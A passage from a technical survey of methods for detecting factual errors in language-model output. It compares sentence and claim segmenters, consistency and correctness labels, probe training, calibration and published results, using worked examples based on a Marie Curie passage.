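*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) cuts sentences into smaller pieces without using a language model. It is a benchmark of 4,873 answers to factual questions, written by four small open models in English, French, Spanish and German. Its segmenter first splits the text into words and punctuation marks. It then compares each one with a list of punctuation marks and stopwords, which are common words such as "the", "in" and "was". It starts a new segment at each match, or only at the first when several matches come in a row. The word splitter leaves most full stops attached to the word before them, so an extra rule starts a new segment after any word that ends in one. Finally, the segmenter converts the character positions into positions in the model's tokens.

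In the third Curie sentence, "She", "won" and "a" are all on the stopword list ("won" as a fragment of "won't"), so they begin a single segment that runs to "Prize". The two commas start the remaining segments. The last one contains little besides the false date, so it locates the error far better than the full sentence does. Like a simple sentence splitter, the full-stop rule wrongly cuts after titles such as "Dr."

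Many of the pieces mean little by themselves. "Marie Curie" is not a claim, and "in Physics" is true or false only in context. When Dentan and colleagues tested two scoring methods that compare the meanings of sentences, they had to supply the eight tokens on either side of each token they scored. Re-encoding such pieces would also require supplying the surrounding context, but reading their hidden states in place would not.

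The segmenter took six seconds to process the whole benchmark, or 0.2% of the time the models needed to write the answers. In principle, it can run about one word behind the model, because a segment is complete when the next one starts. It was designed only for the benchmark's four languages, which have similar punctuation and stopwords.

The segments usually end on a content word, such as "Physics" or "1910". This may suit a probe, because Orgad, Toker and colleagues found the strongest signal at the words that state the answer. But Dentan and colleagues tested only methods based on token probabilities, not hidden states. The best method, CCP, uses a second model to check whether other likely words would have changed the meaning. It reached an AUROC of 0.772 and took 1.24 times as long as generating the answers. Token entropy reached 0.737 and took 0.5% of the generation time, including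 segmentation.

Those scores may be somewhat too high. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled every segment, and the researchers removed every answer in which the two models disagreed on any segment. This removed 1,568 of the 6,448 answers, and with them many of the segments that are hardest to judge.

### Claims extracted by a language model

A second language model can instead read the answer and list its claims. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 for this, with instructions to split compound sentences, replace pronouns with the names they stand for and give each claim's position in the original text. A typical response yielded 12 to 18 claims.

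Using a second model to extract the claims from an answer produces the most meaningful segments, but Dentan and colleagues consider it impractical for monitoring a model in use. The second model has to write out every claim, which they estimate takes at least as much computation as writing the answer. It may also segment the same answer differently on another run, and it can't start until at least one sentence is complete.

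Mapping claims back to tokens also introduces errors. Dentan and colleagues cite Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), who could not match about 5% of their claims to the original tokens. Other claims match more than one stretch of text. "She won her second Nobel Prize in 1910" could correspond to the whole third sentence or just to "in 1910", because the words about chemistry interrupt the claim.

This ambiguity doesn't affect an in-place probe at the last token, because both stretches end at "1910" and the hidden state there doesn't depend on where the segment starts. For the same reason, the probe must give the same score to any two claims that end at the same token. This happens to the claims about the second prize, its field and its date if the mapping assigns them to the whole sentence. Re-encoding the rewritten claims can produce different scores, because each claim has different words.

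### Splitting only some sentences

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, reduce the cost by extracting claims only from sentences that seem to need it. Their method doesn't use a probe. It samples five answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the first answer with the other four. A smaller model estimates the probabilities that an answer supports the sentence, contradicts it or is neutral, and the method averages these over the four answers. If support or contradiction has the highest average, the sentence stays whole. If neutral does, the method calculates

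Δ = |P(support) − P(contradiction)|

The method splits a sentence into claims when Δ is above 0.1 and discards the sentence otherwise. In an answer about the film *Black Swan*, it split "Directed by Darren Aronofsky and co-written by him and Mark Heyman" because another answer agreed about the director but listed different writers. It discarded a closing remark that called the film a dark exploration of perfection.

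The rule can discard sentences it should keep. For example, it might compare the third Curie sentence with four other answers, of which one gives 1910, one gives 1911 and two don't mention the prize. If the predictions are confident, the averages are 0.25 for support, 0.25 for contradiction and 0.5 for neutral. Δ is then zero, so the method discards the sentence as irrelevant even though the answers disagree about the date. If the answer with 1911 had also omitted the prize, Δ would be 0.25 and the sentence would go on to claim extraction.

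Luo and colleagues report that their method splits about a quarter as many sentences as full claim extraction and takes about 60% less time. They evaluated it by correlating uncertainty with FActScore, which measures how many of an answer's claims a reference source supports, so a more negative correlation is better. For biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, the correlation was −0.708, compared with −0.572 for a method that splits every sentence and −0.512 for their method without the adaptive rule. On LongFact, a set of prompts on more varied topics, removing the rule weakened the correlation from −0.370 to −0.292 but left the rank correlation unchanged at −0.461.

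These correlations concern whole answers, so they don't show how well the method locates individual errors. The method also needs the extra samples that a probe is meant to avoid. A sentence-end probe could perhaps choose which sentences to split instead, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

### Learned spans

Zhang and colleagues used their extracted claims to train SpanUQ, a detector with about 25 million parameters that finds spans and scores them in one pass. Its design comes from DETR, an image-recognition system that locates all the objects in a picture at once.

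For Qwen3-14B, SpanUQ averages the hidden states of layers 22, 24 and 26 at every token. It compresses each average from 5,120 numbers to 512 and passes the results through a small transformer. A three-layer decoder then processes 32 vectors called span queries, each of which can find one span. In each layer, the queries first exchange information, which helps prevent duplicate spans, and then collect information from the tokens.

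Each query outputs a validity score and a span's start and end, expressed as fractions of the response's length. In the 35-token Curie passage, "in 1910" runs from about 0.94 to 0.97. SpanUQ keeps the queries whose validity score is at least 0.5. Spans from different queries may overlap, as extracted claims often do.

During training, the Hungarian algorithm assigns each reference claim to a different query so that the total mismatch in position, uncertainty and validity is as small as possible. The assigned queries learn to reproduce their claims, and the rest learn to output a low validity. SpanUQ learns only to find spans for the first 15 passes through the data, then learns to find and score them together.

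To score a span, SpanUQ combines the vectors of the tokens inside it. A soft mask limits the calculation to the predicted span:

m(t) = sigmoid(τ(t − b)) · sigmoid(τ(e − t))

Here t is a token's position, b and e are the predicted start and end of the span, and τ controls how sharp the mask's edges are. The mask is close to 1 well inside the span and close to 0 well outside it. An attention step then combines the tokens within the span into one vector, giving more weight to the most informative ones. Replacing this step with a plain average lowered the AUROC of an intermediate version from 0.920 to 0.897. SpanUQ adds the combined vector to the query and calculates an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. It then runs the decoder again with the first results as extra input. The final score is 70% the second estimate and 30% the first.

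In use, all this takes less than 50 milliseconds for a response that the language model needs two to five seconds to write. Preparation takes much longer and must be done for each language model: generating the samples takes about 40 GPU-hours, extracting and checking the claims costs about $1,000, and training takes three to nine hours on one GPU. SpanUQ also needs the finished response, because it gives positions as fractions of the response's length. The 32 queries limit the number of spans. Biographies in the test set average about 25 claims, so answers only somewhat longer would exceed the limit.

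Zhang and colleagues trained a separate SpanUQ for Mistral-7B and for each of four Qwen3 models. The AUROCs ranged from 0.908 for Mistral-7B to 0.944 for Qwen3-4B. A simpler neural-network probe reached 0.863 to 0.893, even though it received the reference boundaries. The labels measure how often 20 further samples contradict a claim, so the AUROCs show how well the scores predict disagreement with those samples, not whether the claims are false.

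They also come from a single training run per model. Averaged over five runs with different random seeds, the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.884 to 0.930, and every model's headline run scored above its average. On Mistral-7B, using the average reduces SpanUQ's lead over the simpler probe from 0.045 to 0.021.

In a separate test, human annotators checked 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B and found factual errors in 18.6% of them. Rejecting the 20% of spans with the highest SpanUQ scores reduced the error rate among the rest to 10.5%, compared with 12.8% for the simpler probe. Keeping only the most certain 40% reduced it to 6.3%. The scores therefore help to find false claims, but they also flag many true ones. About 372 of the 2,000 spans contained errors, and about 168 of those were among the 1,600 kept. The other 204 or so were among the 400 rejected, so roughly half of the rejected spans were correct.

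The choice of labels can change which method scores better. SelfCheckGPT easily beats token entropy on the disagreement labels, with an AUROC of 0.808 against 0.603. On the human judgments it does slightly worse than token entropy, leaving an error rate of 16.1% after the same rejection, compared with 15.2%.

### Comparing segmenters

Zhang and colleagues also tested several segmenters with one neural-network probe, again on Qwen3-14B. The BIO tagger marks each token as the beginning of a span, inside one or outside one. Precision is the share of segments that match a reference claim, recall is the share of reference claims that a segment matches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

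| Segmenter | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-token windows | 0.415 | 0.932 | 0.574 | 0.840 |
| 20-token windows | 0.614 | 0.699 | 0.653 | 0.853 |
| 40-token windows | 0.708 | 0.415 | 0.524 | 0.860 |
| Sentences | 0.849 | 0.479 | 0.613 | 0.861 |
| Named entities | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.777 |
| BIO tagger | 0.046 | 0.260 | 0.079 | 0.763 |
| SpanUQ | 0.857 | 0.970 | 0.910 | 0.927 |

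Sentences have low recall partly because the reference spans are claims. If the matching is one-to-one, a sentence with several claims can match only one of them. The three Curie sentences, for example, could match at most three of the seven claims in the earlier table, a recall of 0.43. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of segments per reference claim. For sentences this is 0.56, which is the highest recall they could have reached even if every sentence had matched a claim. The BIO tagger's recall is also limited, because it can't represent overlapping spans.

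SpanUQ's F1 of 0.910 also allows for inexact boundaries, because a segment matches a claim if the tokens they share make up at least 30% of all the tokens in either. If the reference span were the third Curie sentence without its full stop, "She won a second Nobel Prize" would share six of that span's twelve tokens and count as a match, even though it ends before the false date. A probe that combines many tokens may tolerate some errors of this kind, but one that reads only the segment's last token would miss the date.

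The AUROCs are harder to interpret. They probably don't cover the same claims, since one-to-one matching leaves many claims without a sentence. The paper's tables also give inconsistent scores for the probe. With the reference boundaries, it scores 0.881 in the main results, and a similar probe scores 0.904 in a comparison of layers. With SpanUQ's imperfect boundaries, it scores 0.927. Better boundaries should not make a probe worse, so the tests must have differed in some other way that the paper doesn't explain. Using sentences lowers AUROC by 0.020, 0.043 or 0.066, depending on which of the three scores is the right comparison.

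Sentences and 40-token windows score about the same, at 0.861 and 0.860. This suggests that grammatical boundaries matter little to a probe that combines all the tokens in a segment. The result may not hold for a probe that reads only the last token, which Zhang and colleagues did not test on any of these segments. The advantage of learned spans may also be larger or smaller for such a probe.

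## What is the probe trained to predict, and how does it produce a score?

The meaning of a probe's score depends on the labels used to train it. Correctness labels indicate whether a segment of the model's output agrees with the facts or a reference answer, while consistency labels indicate how much the model's own samples disagree about that segment. The training procedure is the same for both, but a probe trained on consistency labels can find errors only to the extent that errors and disagreement are correlated.

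### Correctness labels

The easiest correctness labels to obtain come from questions with reference answers. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues used a word-overlap score called F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Suppose the reference for the date of Curie's chemistry prize is "10 December 1911", the day of the ceremony. The wrong answer "10 December 1910" scores 0.67, which is higher than the 0.5 for the correct answer "1911".

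For longer answers, they asked GPT-4 whether the answer meant the same as the reference. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge every answer. They avoided overlap measures because reference answers are often incomplete, the cut-off between right and wrong is arbitrary, and the measure's errors can be related to the uncertainty scores being tested, for instance if both depend on answer length.

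Most sentences in a biography have no reference answer, so a retrieval-based checker searches for a source, such as an encyclopedia article, and a language model compares the claim with it. An article that gives 1911 contradicts the date in the Curie passage. If the checker finds nothing about a claim, the claim may be false or the search may have missed the right page. A probe trained on labels that count every unsupported claim as wrong could end up flagging obscure topics.

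Human judgment avoids some of these problems but costs more. Zhang and colleagues paid five annotators a $100 gift card each to judge 400 spans apiece, with an external source for every judgment. At that rate of 25 cents per span, labelling the 256,000 spans in their training set would have cost $64,000.

### Semantic Entropy Probes

Kossen and colleagues introduced consistency labels for probes partly to avoid this expense. For each question in four question-answering datasets, the language model writes one greedy answer, and the program stores its hidden states. The model then writes ten more answers at temperature 1. The label is the discrete semantic entropy of those ten answers.

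The researchers turned each entropy into a label of 0 (low) or 1 (high). They chose the threshold γ that minimises

Σ_low (Hⱼ − mean_low)² + Σ_high (Hⱼ − mean_high)²

where Hⱼ is the semantic entropy of question j, and the two sums cover the questions below and above γ. Say that five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.04 and 1.61, with the Curie date as the fourth. A threshold between 0.33 and 1.04 gives a total of 0.24. Moving it one question down gives 0.82, and one question up gives 0.72. The Curie question therefore gets the label 1, the same as the question with 1.61. Splitting the questions into equal halves worked slightly less well, and early tests with graded labels brought no improvement.

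At the end of the answer, the probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. This may be because the entropy label is assigned to the question rather than to the answer whose hidden state the probe reads.

Most of these answers were a few words long. The probes also worked in a second set of experiments, where the prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so that the last token of the answer was normally also the end of a sentence. The later layers generally gave the best results for short answers, but for full sentences the best layers were more often in the middle, perhaps because the last layers mainly help predict the next token.

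To test whether the probe relied on superficial patterns, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer along with each TriviaQA question. The semantic entropy of the model's answers fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although the probe's training data contained no such passages. But a superficial pattern probably explains one of the best results. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even early layers gave very high AUROCs for Llama 2 7B. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned to recognise yes–no questions, which have few possible answers and so tend to have low entropy.

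The paper's main claim is that these probes transfer to new datasets better than probes trained on correctness labels. The researchers used both kinds to detect wrong answers, across six combinations of model and answer length. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, neither kind was consistently better. The entropy-trained probes' AUROC ranged from 0.020 lower to 0.028 higher. On datasets absent from training, it was higher in all six combinations, by 0.022 to 0.105. The entropy-trained probes still did worse than sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly.

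Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. Semantic entropy is a property of the model, so hidden states may represent it more directly than they represent truth. Consistent with this, probes predicted entropy better than they predicted correctness. Alternatively, correctness-trained probes may have learned features specific to a dataset, such as a topic on which the model happens to be accurate. The training setup made this easy, because for the averages above, Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on a single dataset, usually with 1,000 or 2,000 examples, and tested it on the others. (A figure caption instead describes training on all datasets but one.) The result is good evidence that entropy labels help when the training data are narrow. A correctness-trained probe with more varied training data might lose less accuracy on new datasets.

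### What later work found

*Semantic Entropy Neurons*, a follow-up by Han, Kossen and colleagues, found that a probe could predict semantic entropy equally well from a very small number of neurons (single entries of the hidden state). Changing the values of those neurons also changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers.

Cao and colleagues used a different label, the probability the model assigns to the option containing its greedy answer in a multiple-choice question. To build the question, they sample several answers, group them by meaning and present each group as an option, along with "None of the above". Unlike semantic entropy, this label can differ between the answers 1910 and 1911. Used directly as an uncertainty measure, it also detected errors better than semantic entropy did. For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, with eight extra samples, its AUROC was 0.940, compared with 0.844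 for semantic entropy.

They trained a probe on these probabilities using 70% of the TriviaQA questions. On the remaining 30%, it did about as well as a probe trained on correctness. On Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, it did substantially better than both that probe and a semantic entropy probe. This supports the idea that labels derived from the model itself transfer well, though both datasets consist of short factual questions.

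The comparison is weaker evidence about whether semantic entropy is a poor label, because it used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. A semantic entropy probe outputs the probability of high entropy, which isn't meant to equal the probability of an error, so it can get a bad Brier score even if it ranks the answers well.

### A consistency label for each claim

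Semantic entropy doesn't distinguish between several claims in one answer. Zhang and colleagues label each claim separately, using 20 samples of the whole response. A language model judges whether each sample supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The label is

u = contradicting samples / (contradicting samples + supporting samples)

Of the 20 invented Curie samples, seven support the 1910 claim, nine contradict it and four don't mention a date. The label is 9/16, or about 0.56.

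If the passage had correctly given 1911, six samples would have supported the claim and ten would have contradicted it, for a label of 0.63. Both labels reasonably describe how often the model's samples disagree with the claim, but the true date would get a higher uncertainty label than the false one.

Leaving out samples that don't mention a claim also means that some labels are based on few samples. If only one sample mentions the claim, the label has to be 0 or 1. One misjudged sample changes the label by 0.5 when two samples mention the claim, and by 0.06 when 16 do. The paper argues that the change is at most 0.05, which is true only when all 20 samples mention the claim. Zhang and colleagues drop claims that no sample mentions.

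Most labels are close to one end of the scale: about 62% are below 0.1 and 18% are above 0.9. To compare them with the facts, the researchers used the 2,000 human judgments, treating a label of at least 0.5 as a prediction that the span was wrong. Labels and annotators agreed on 89.4% of spans. Because most spans are correct, much of this agreement would occur by chance. Random verdicts with the same shares of right and wrong would agree on about 72%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the labels cover:

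κ = (0.894 − 0.723) / (1 − 0.723) ≈ 0.618

Zhang and colleagues describe this as comparable to the agreement between two human annotators in other work. They could not measure annotator agreement in their own study because no two annotators judged the same span.

Spans with higher labels contained errors more often. Annotators found errors in 5.8% of spans with labels below 0.2, in 47.0% of those between 0.4 and 0.6, and in 87.6% of those at 0.8 or above. But of the 291 spans with labels of at least 0.5, 22.3% were factually correct. The researchers examined 45 of these correct spans and concluded that the samples did disagree in 40 of them. In the other five, the claim was ambiguous or the labelling was faulty, for example because the judging model treated a difference in wording as a contradiction. Better labelling would therefore remove few of the high labels on correct spans.

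The opposite mistake matters more for finding errors. If every Curie sample with a date had given 1910, the label would be 0, and the probe would learn to give a low score to a false claim. Zhang and colleagues found errors in only 8.6% of the spans with labels below 0.5, but there are so many of these spans that they contain about 147 of the roughly 373 errors in the sample, or 39%. Around 90 of those 147 errors were in spans with labels below 0.2, where the samples repeated the error almost every time.

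A probe trained on these labels might still give some repeated errors a high score, if their hidden states resemble those of errors that vary. But each repeated error in the training data trains the probe to give such errors a low score. Correctness labels don't have this problem, which is one reason the probes of Tan and colleagues could detect many self-consistent errors.

### From claim labels to a sentence label

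A probe that reads only the hidden state at the full stop needs one label for the whole sentence, which may contain several claims. The table shows three ways to combine the claim labels, using the seven Curie claims from the previous section. The last column uses contradiction rates, on the assumption that the samples contradict none of the six true claims.

| Sentence | Claims | Any false claim | Share of false claims | Worst claim |
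|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Physics prize, 1903 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemistry prize, 1910 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Labelling a sentence as wrong if it contains any false claim suits a user who wants to know which sentences to check. But a long sentence has more opportunities to be wrong, so a probe can score well by estimating how many claims a sentence contains. Using the share of false claims as the label largely prevents this. It suits someone who wants to estimate the accuracy of a whole text, provided that they weight each sentence by its number of claims. Its drawback is that adding true claims to a sentence lowers the label, even if the false claims remain. If the third sentence had seven more true claims, its label would drop from 0.33 to 0.1, although the date would be just as wrong.

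Labeling a sentence by its worst claim gives the same result as the any-false rule when claim labels are 0 or 1, and differs only when they are graded. For the third sentence, averaging the contradiction rates would give 0.19, while taking the highest gives 0.56. The maximum is sensitive to noise, however, because one badly judged claim can determine the label.

Some sentences, such as "Her life continues to inspire", contain nothing to check. Under all three rules, a program that doesn't handle them separately would label them as correct. The probe might then learn to distinguish sentences with factual claims from ones without, which would raise the AUROC without helping to find errors. It is safer to leave these sentences out of both training and testing.

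### From hidden states to a probability

Once the labels are ready, the first step is to run the language model over each prompt and finished answer and store the hidden state at the end of every segment. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, storing all layers at 16-bit precision takes about 260 kilobytes per segment, or 26 gigabytes for 100,000 segments. Many people store every layer for a small sample, choose one layer, and store only that layer for the rest.

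The next step is to divide the data into training, validation and test sets, with all segments from one answer in the same set. Hidden states from the same answer share features such as topic and style, and its segments often have similar labels, since a model that knows little about a person tends to make several mistakes. If two sentences of a biography are in the training set and a third is in the test set, the probe can do well by recognising the biography, which would not help it on new text. For the same reason, several answers about one person should stay together. Zhang and colleagues divided their data by prompt, with 17,494 for training, 500 for validation and 2,000 for testing, so all claims from one response were in the same set.

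The validation set is then used to choose the layer. Zhang and colleagues trained separate neural-network probes on individual layers of Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. AUROCs were 0.832–0.862 for the first layers, rose to 0.893–0.897 for the best ones (about layers 20 to 26), and fell to 0.870–0.882 for the last five. Averaging the hidden states of layers 22, 24 and 26 gave 0.904, and adding four more layers did not improve this. Using the last layer by default would have lowered the AUROC by about 0.02.

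The best layer can depend on the label as well as the model. Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers into one vector. For Llama 3 70B, they used layers 76 to 80 to predict semantic entropy but layers 31 to 35 to predict correctness. Choosing layers by test score instead of validation score would inflate the results, particularly with 80 layers to choose from.

Next, the program standardises each entry of the hidden state by subtracting the entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training set. The following step applies the same penalty to all weights. Without standardising, an entry with a small range would need a larger weight to have the same effect, so it would incur a larger penalty just because of its scale.

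The optimiser then fits the classifier by minimising

average loss + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. This is called L2 regularisation. Replacing the squares with absolute values gives L1 regularisation, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Han and colleagues used it to find their small set of neurons. Some penalty is essential because hidden states have so many entries. Five layers of Llama 3 70B make a vector of 40,960 numbers, and Kossen and colleagues had 1,000 training examples for that model. With that many weights, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random.

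### Calibration

The classifier's score lies between 0 and 1 but may not be a reliable probability. Temperature scaling adjusts the score by dividing w · h + b by a constant T before the sigmoid. With T = 2, a value of 2 becomes 1, and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits a rising step function from scores to observed error rates. Both methods should be fitted on data not used to train the classifier, since its scores on the training set are usually too extreme.

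Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, measured how isotonic regression changed calibration error for four models on multiple-choice exam questions. For the simplest confidence score, the probability of the option the model chose, the error fell from 0.093–0.258 to 0.013–0.024. For linear probes on hidden states, it fell from 0.029–0.038 to 0.026–0.031, so after isotonic regression the simple score was slightly better calibrated on every model. But on Qwen3-8B, the simple score had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.83 for the probe.

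A probe trained on consistency labels can be well calibrated even though its scores aren't probabilities of error. SpanUQ's calibration error of 0.013, for example, comes from comparing its scores with labels from the model's own samples. Similarly, a score of 0.8 from a calibrated semantic entropy probe means an 80% chance of high entropy. Converting that score into a probability of error requires recalibrating it with correctness labels. A few hundred labels may be enough, because temperature scaling and similar methods fit only one or two parameters.

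### Linear, Bayesian, tree-based and neural probes

A Bayesian linear probe has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The distribution starts centred on zero and narrows with more training examples. If it is Gaussian, its centre ends up at the value L2 regularisation would have given the weight. The probe also keeps the distribution's remaining spread, which makes predictions less certain for hidden states unlike those in the training data.

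Dakhmouche and colleagues use Bayesian regression in a more roundabout way. Their models predict how each neuron changes from one layer to the next, given the whole previous layer. One set of models trains on questions the language model answered correctly, and another on questions it got wrong. For a new answer, they calculate

r = ln [p(change | previous layer, correct) / p(change | previous layer, incorrect)]

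A positive r means that the change looks more like those in correct answers. A regularised linear classifier combines the 100 most informative r values, out of more than 100,000, into one score. The table compares this probe with the same classifier trained on raw hidden states, and with one trained on a simpler version of r that ignores the previous layer. All three probes also use the probability of the chosen option, and the second column shows the results for that probability alone.

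| Model | Chosen option | Raw hidden states | Bayesian regression | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8089 | 0.8112 | 0.8119 | 0.8121 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6498 | 0.8289 | 0.8291 | 0.8289 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.7905 | 0.7947 | 0.7948 | 0.7964 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.7430 | 0.7694 | 0.7700 | 0.7725 |

The Bayesian step adds at most 0.0007 to the AUROC of a probe on raw hidden states, which is less than the scores varied between the five parts of the data used for testing. The probe without this step did as well or better on three of the four models. The full method does much better than the chosen option's probability for Qwen3-8B and modestly better for the other models, but nearly all of that gain remains without the Bayesian step.

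Tree-based probes, such as random forests and gradient boosting, make a series of yes–no splits, each usually on one entry of the hidden state. They can represent interactions between entries that a linear probe misses. But if the information lies along a direction that involves thousands of entries, a tree needs many splits to approximate what a linear probe computes with one weighted sum. Compressing the hidden states first, for instance to their 50 main directions of variation, reduces this problem. This comparison is based on how trees work, not on measurements.

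There is more evidence for neural probes, but little of it isolates the effect of the classifier type. Zhang and colleagues compared two existing detectors that give one score per response. In their implementation, HaloScope is a linear classifier on averaged and compressed hidden states. HaMI, the adaptive token-selection detector mentioned earlier, is a small neural network. Across five models, the average AUROC on individual claims was 0.820 for HaloScope and 0.794 for HaMI. But they trained HaloScope on about 17,000 responses and HaMI on only 5,000, so the result doesn't show that linear probes are better. SpanUQ did better than both, but it also scores each claim separately and has far more parameters.

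A regularised linear probe is a sensible first choice for a few thousand labelled sentences. It trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, and a more complex probe is worth using only if it performs better on the validation set.

### Scoring a whole answer

An application may need one score for an answer in order to decide whether to show it. Suppose that a calibrated probe gives the three Curie sentences error probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60. The average, 0.25, estimates the share of wrong sentences. The maximum, 0.60, belongs to the most doubtful sentence. If errors in different sentences were independent, the probability of at least one error would be

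1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 0.66

The chance of at least one error rises quickly with the length of the answer. If errors are independent, an answer with 25 sentences that each score 0.05 has a 72% chance of containing an error, even though its average score is 0.05. Errors tend to cluster in answers about unfamiliar subjects, so the formula usually overstates the risk. The combined score needs its own calibration on whole answers.

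SpanUQ combines its claim scores into a score for the whole answer, learning how much weight to give each claim. For Qwen3-14B, the combined scores reached an AUROC of 0.948 at identifying answers whose average label was at least 0.3, compared with 0.805 for semantic entropy. A simpler neural-network probe reached 0.956 when given the reference boundaries, so the advantage over semantic entropy seems to come from scoring claims separately rather than from SpanUQ's design. For Qwen3-4B, the combined scores ranked answers well but were about 0.2 too high on average.

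### The cost compared with repeated sampling

Once the hidden state is available, a linear probe on 4,096 numbers needs about 4,000 multiplications to produce a score. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion to process a single token, so scoring every sentence adds almost nothing to the computation for an answer. Estimating uncertainty from ten extra samples requires the model to generate ten more answers.

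Training on consistency labels requires extra samples, but only once for each language model. For 2,000 questions with ten samples each, the model writes 20,000 extra answers. Sampling at the time of use would require the same number after 2,000 questions, and the probe saves computation on every question after that. A new language model needs a new probe, so the sampling has to be repeated. Correctness labels need no extra samples, only the money or effort to check the answers.

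Sampling can also work with fewer than the usual ten answers. On TriviaQA, the multiple-choice method of Cao and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.933 with two extra samples for Qwen2.5-32B, almost as high as the 0.940 it reached with eight. This makes sampling a strong alternative to a probe for short answers, but it is less attractive for long ones. The labelling procedure of Zhang and colleagues, for example, requires 20 further responses and 300 separate judgments for a response with 15 claims.

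## How well do probes find false statements in long factual answers?

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a probe has to tell them apart within the same text. In the two most detailed studies, probes reach AUROCs of about 0.75 for whole claims and between 0.85 and 0.90 for named entities. The tests differ too much to conclude that errors in entities are easier to detect.

### Claims read on their own

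In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes up to 512 tokens about a topic, and GPT-4o-mini extracts the claims. The model that wrote the text, or a smaller one, then processes each claim separately. A probe reads the hidden state at one token of the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In a biography of the scholar Alexander Vovin, for example, the probe gave a probability of 0.48 to the false claim that he was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

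The researchers trained the probes on claims from answers to LongFact prompts, which cover many topics. An automatic checker with web search labeled the claims for correctness at about $6.60 per 1,000, so labeling the largest training set of 4,469 claims cost about $30. The test claims came from biographies of 30 people, and the FActScore checker compared them with Wikipedia.

GPT-4o-mini ends every claim with a punctuation mark, so the last token is normally a full stop and the second-last belongs to the final word. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best AUROCs on validation data were 0.797 at the last token, 0.771 at the second-last and 0.551 at the first. This is some evidence that probes work better at the full stop than at the word before it. But the gap is only 0.026, was measured on one model, and may not hold for sentences in running text. Using gradient-boosted trees instead of a linear probe,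 or five layers instead of one, changed the result by less than 0.01.

For a probe trained on LongFact, the change of topic lowered the AUROC from 0.800 on held-out LongFact claims to 0.750 on biographies. For a probe trained on biographies and tested on LongFact, it fell from 0.862 to 0.711. Biographies resemble one another, so a probe can do well on them by learning patterns that don't help on other topics.

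### Does a larger model help?

The table shows AUROCs on the test biographies. The model in the first column processes the claims.

| Model | Its own text | GPT-4o-mini's text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.708 |

Han and colleagues call the results on a model's own text "in-domain", even though the topics change from LongFact to biographies. These scores therefore already include transfer across topics.

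They also report that performance rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the rise is small on the models' own text. The largest model has about 135 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its AUROC is 0.032 higher, or less than 0.005 per doubling. The margins of error are around 0.01. The training and test data also differed between models. The probe for the 405B model had nearly three times as many training claims as the one for the 3B model. Each model wrote its own test claims, and 34% of the 3B model's were true, compared with 71% of the 70B model's.

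Every probe was tested on the same claims from GPT-4o-mini's text, and the gain was 0.083. This is better evidence for an effect of model size, although the training sets still differed. But the 8B probe outscored the 70B probe on human-labelled claims in biographies from three older commercial systems, with 0.732, 0.698 and 0.628 against 0.701, 0.650 and 0.605. The 8B probe also scored 0.767 on text by the 405B model, slightly above the 0.758 of that model's own probe. Re-encoding a very large model's text with a small model may therefore work about as well for checking its claims.

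The probes ranked claims better than semantic entropy, P(True) and SelfCheckGPT. They did about as well as graph-based methods and used up to 100 times less computation. Graph-based methods sample several answers and measure how claims are connected to them. The probes had the advantage of thousands of labelled claims, which the sampling methods don't use. To save money, the researchers ran semantic entropy on only a fifth of the test claims. All the methods compared need a second model to extract the claims.

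Han and colleagues describe their scores as well calibrated, but their evidence is that accuracy rises as they discard the lowest-scoring claims, which only tests how well the scores rank claims.

### Claims scored in the running text

An uncertainty head also scores whole claims, but it uses signals that the language model computed while writing them. The head in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) is a small transformer with about 10 million parameters. For every token, it receives the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and the attention weights that link the token to a few preceding ones. A marker identifies the tokens that belong to the claim. The head processes the whole text, averages its outputs over the claim's tokens and converts the average into one score. This adds about 5% to the generation time, not counting claim extraction.

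The researchers report PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. A detector that scores claims at random gets a PR-AUC equal to the share of claims that are false, so 0.5 can be a very good result when false claims are rare.

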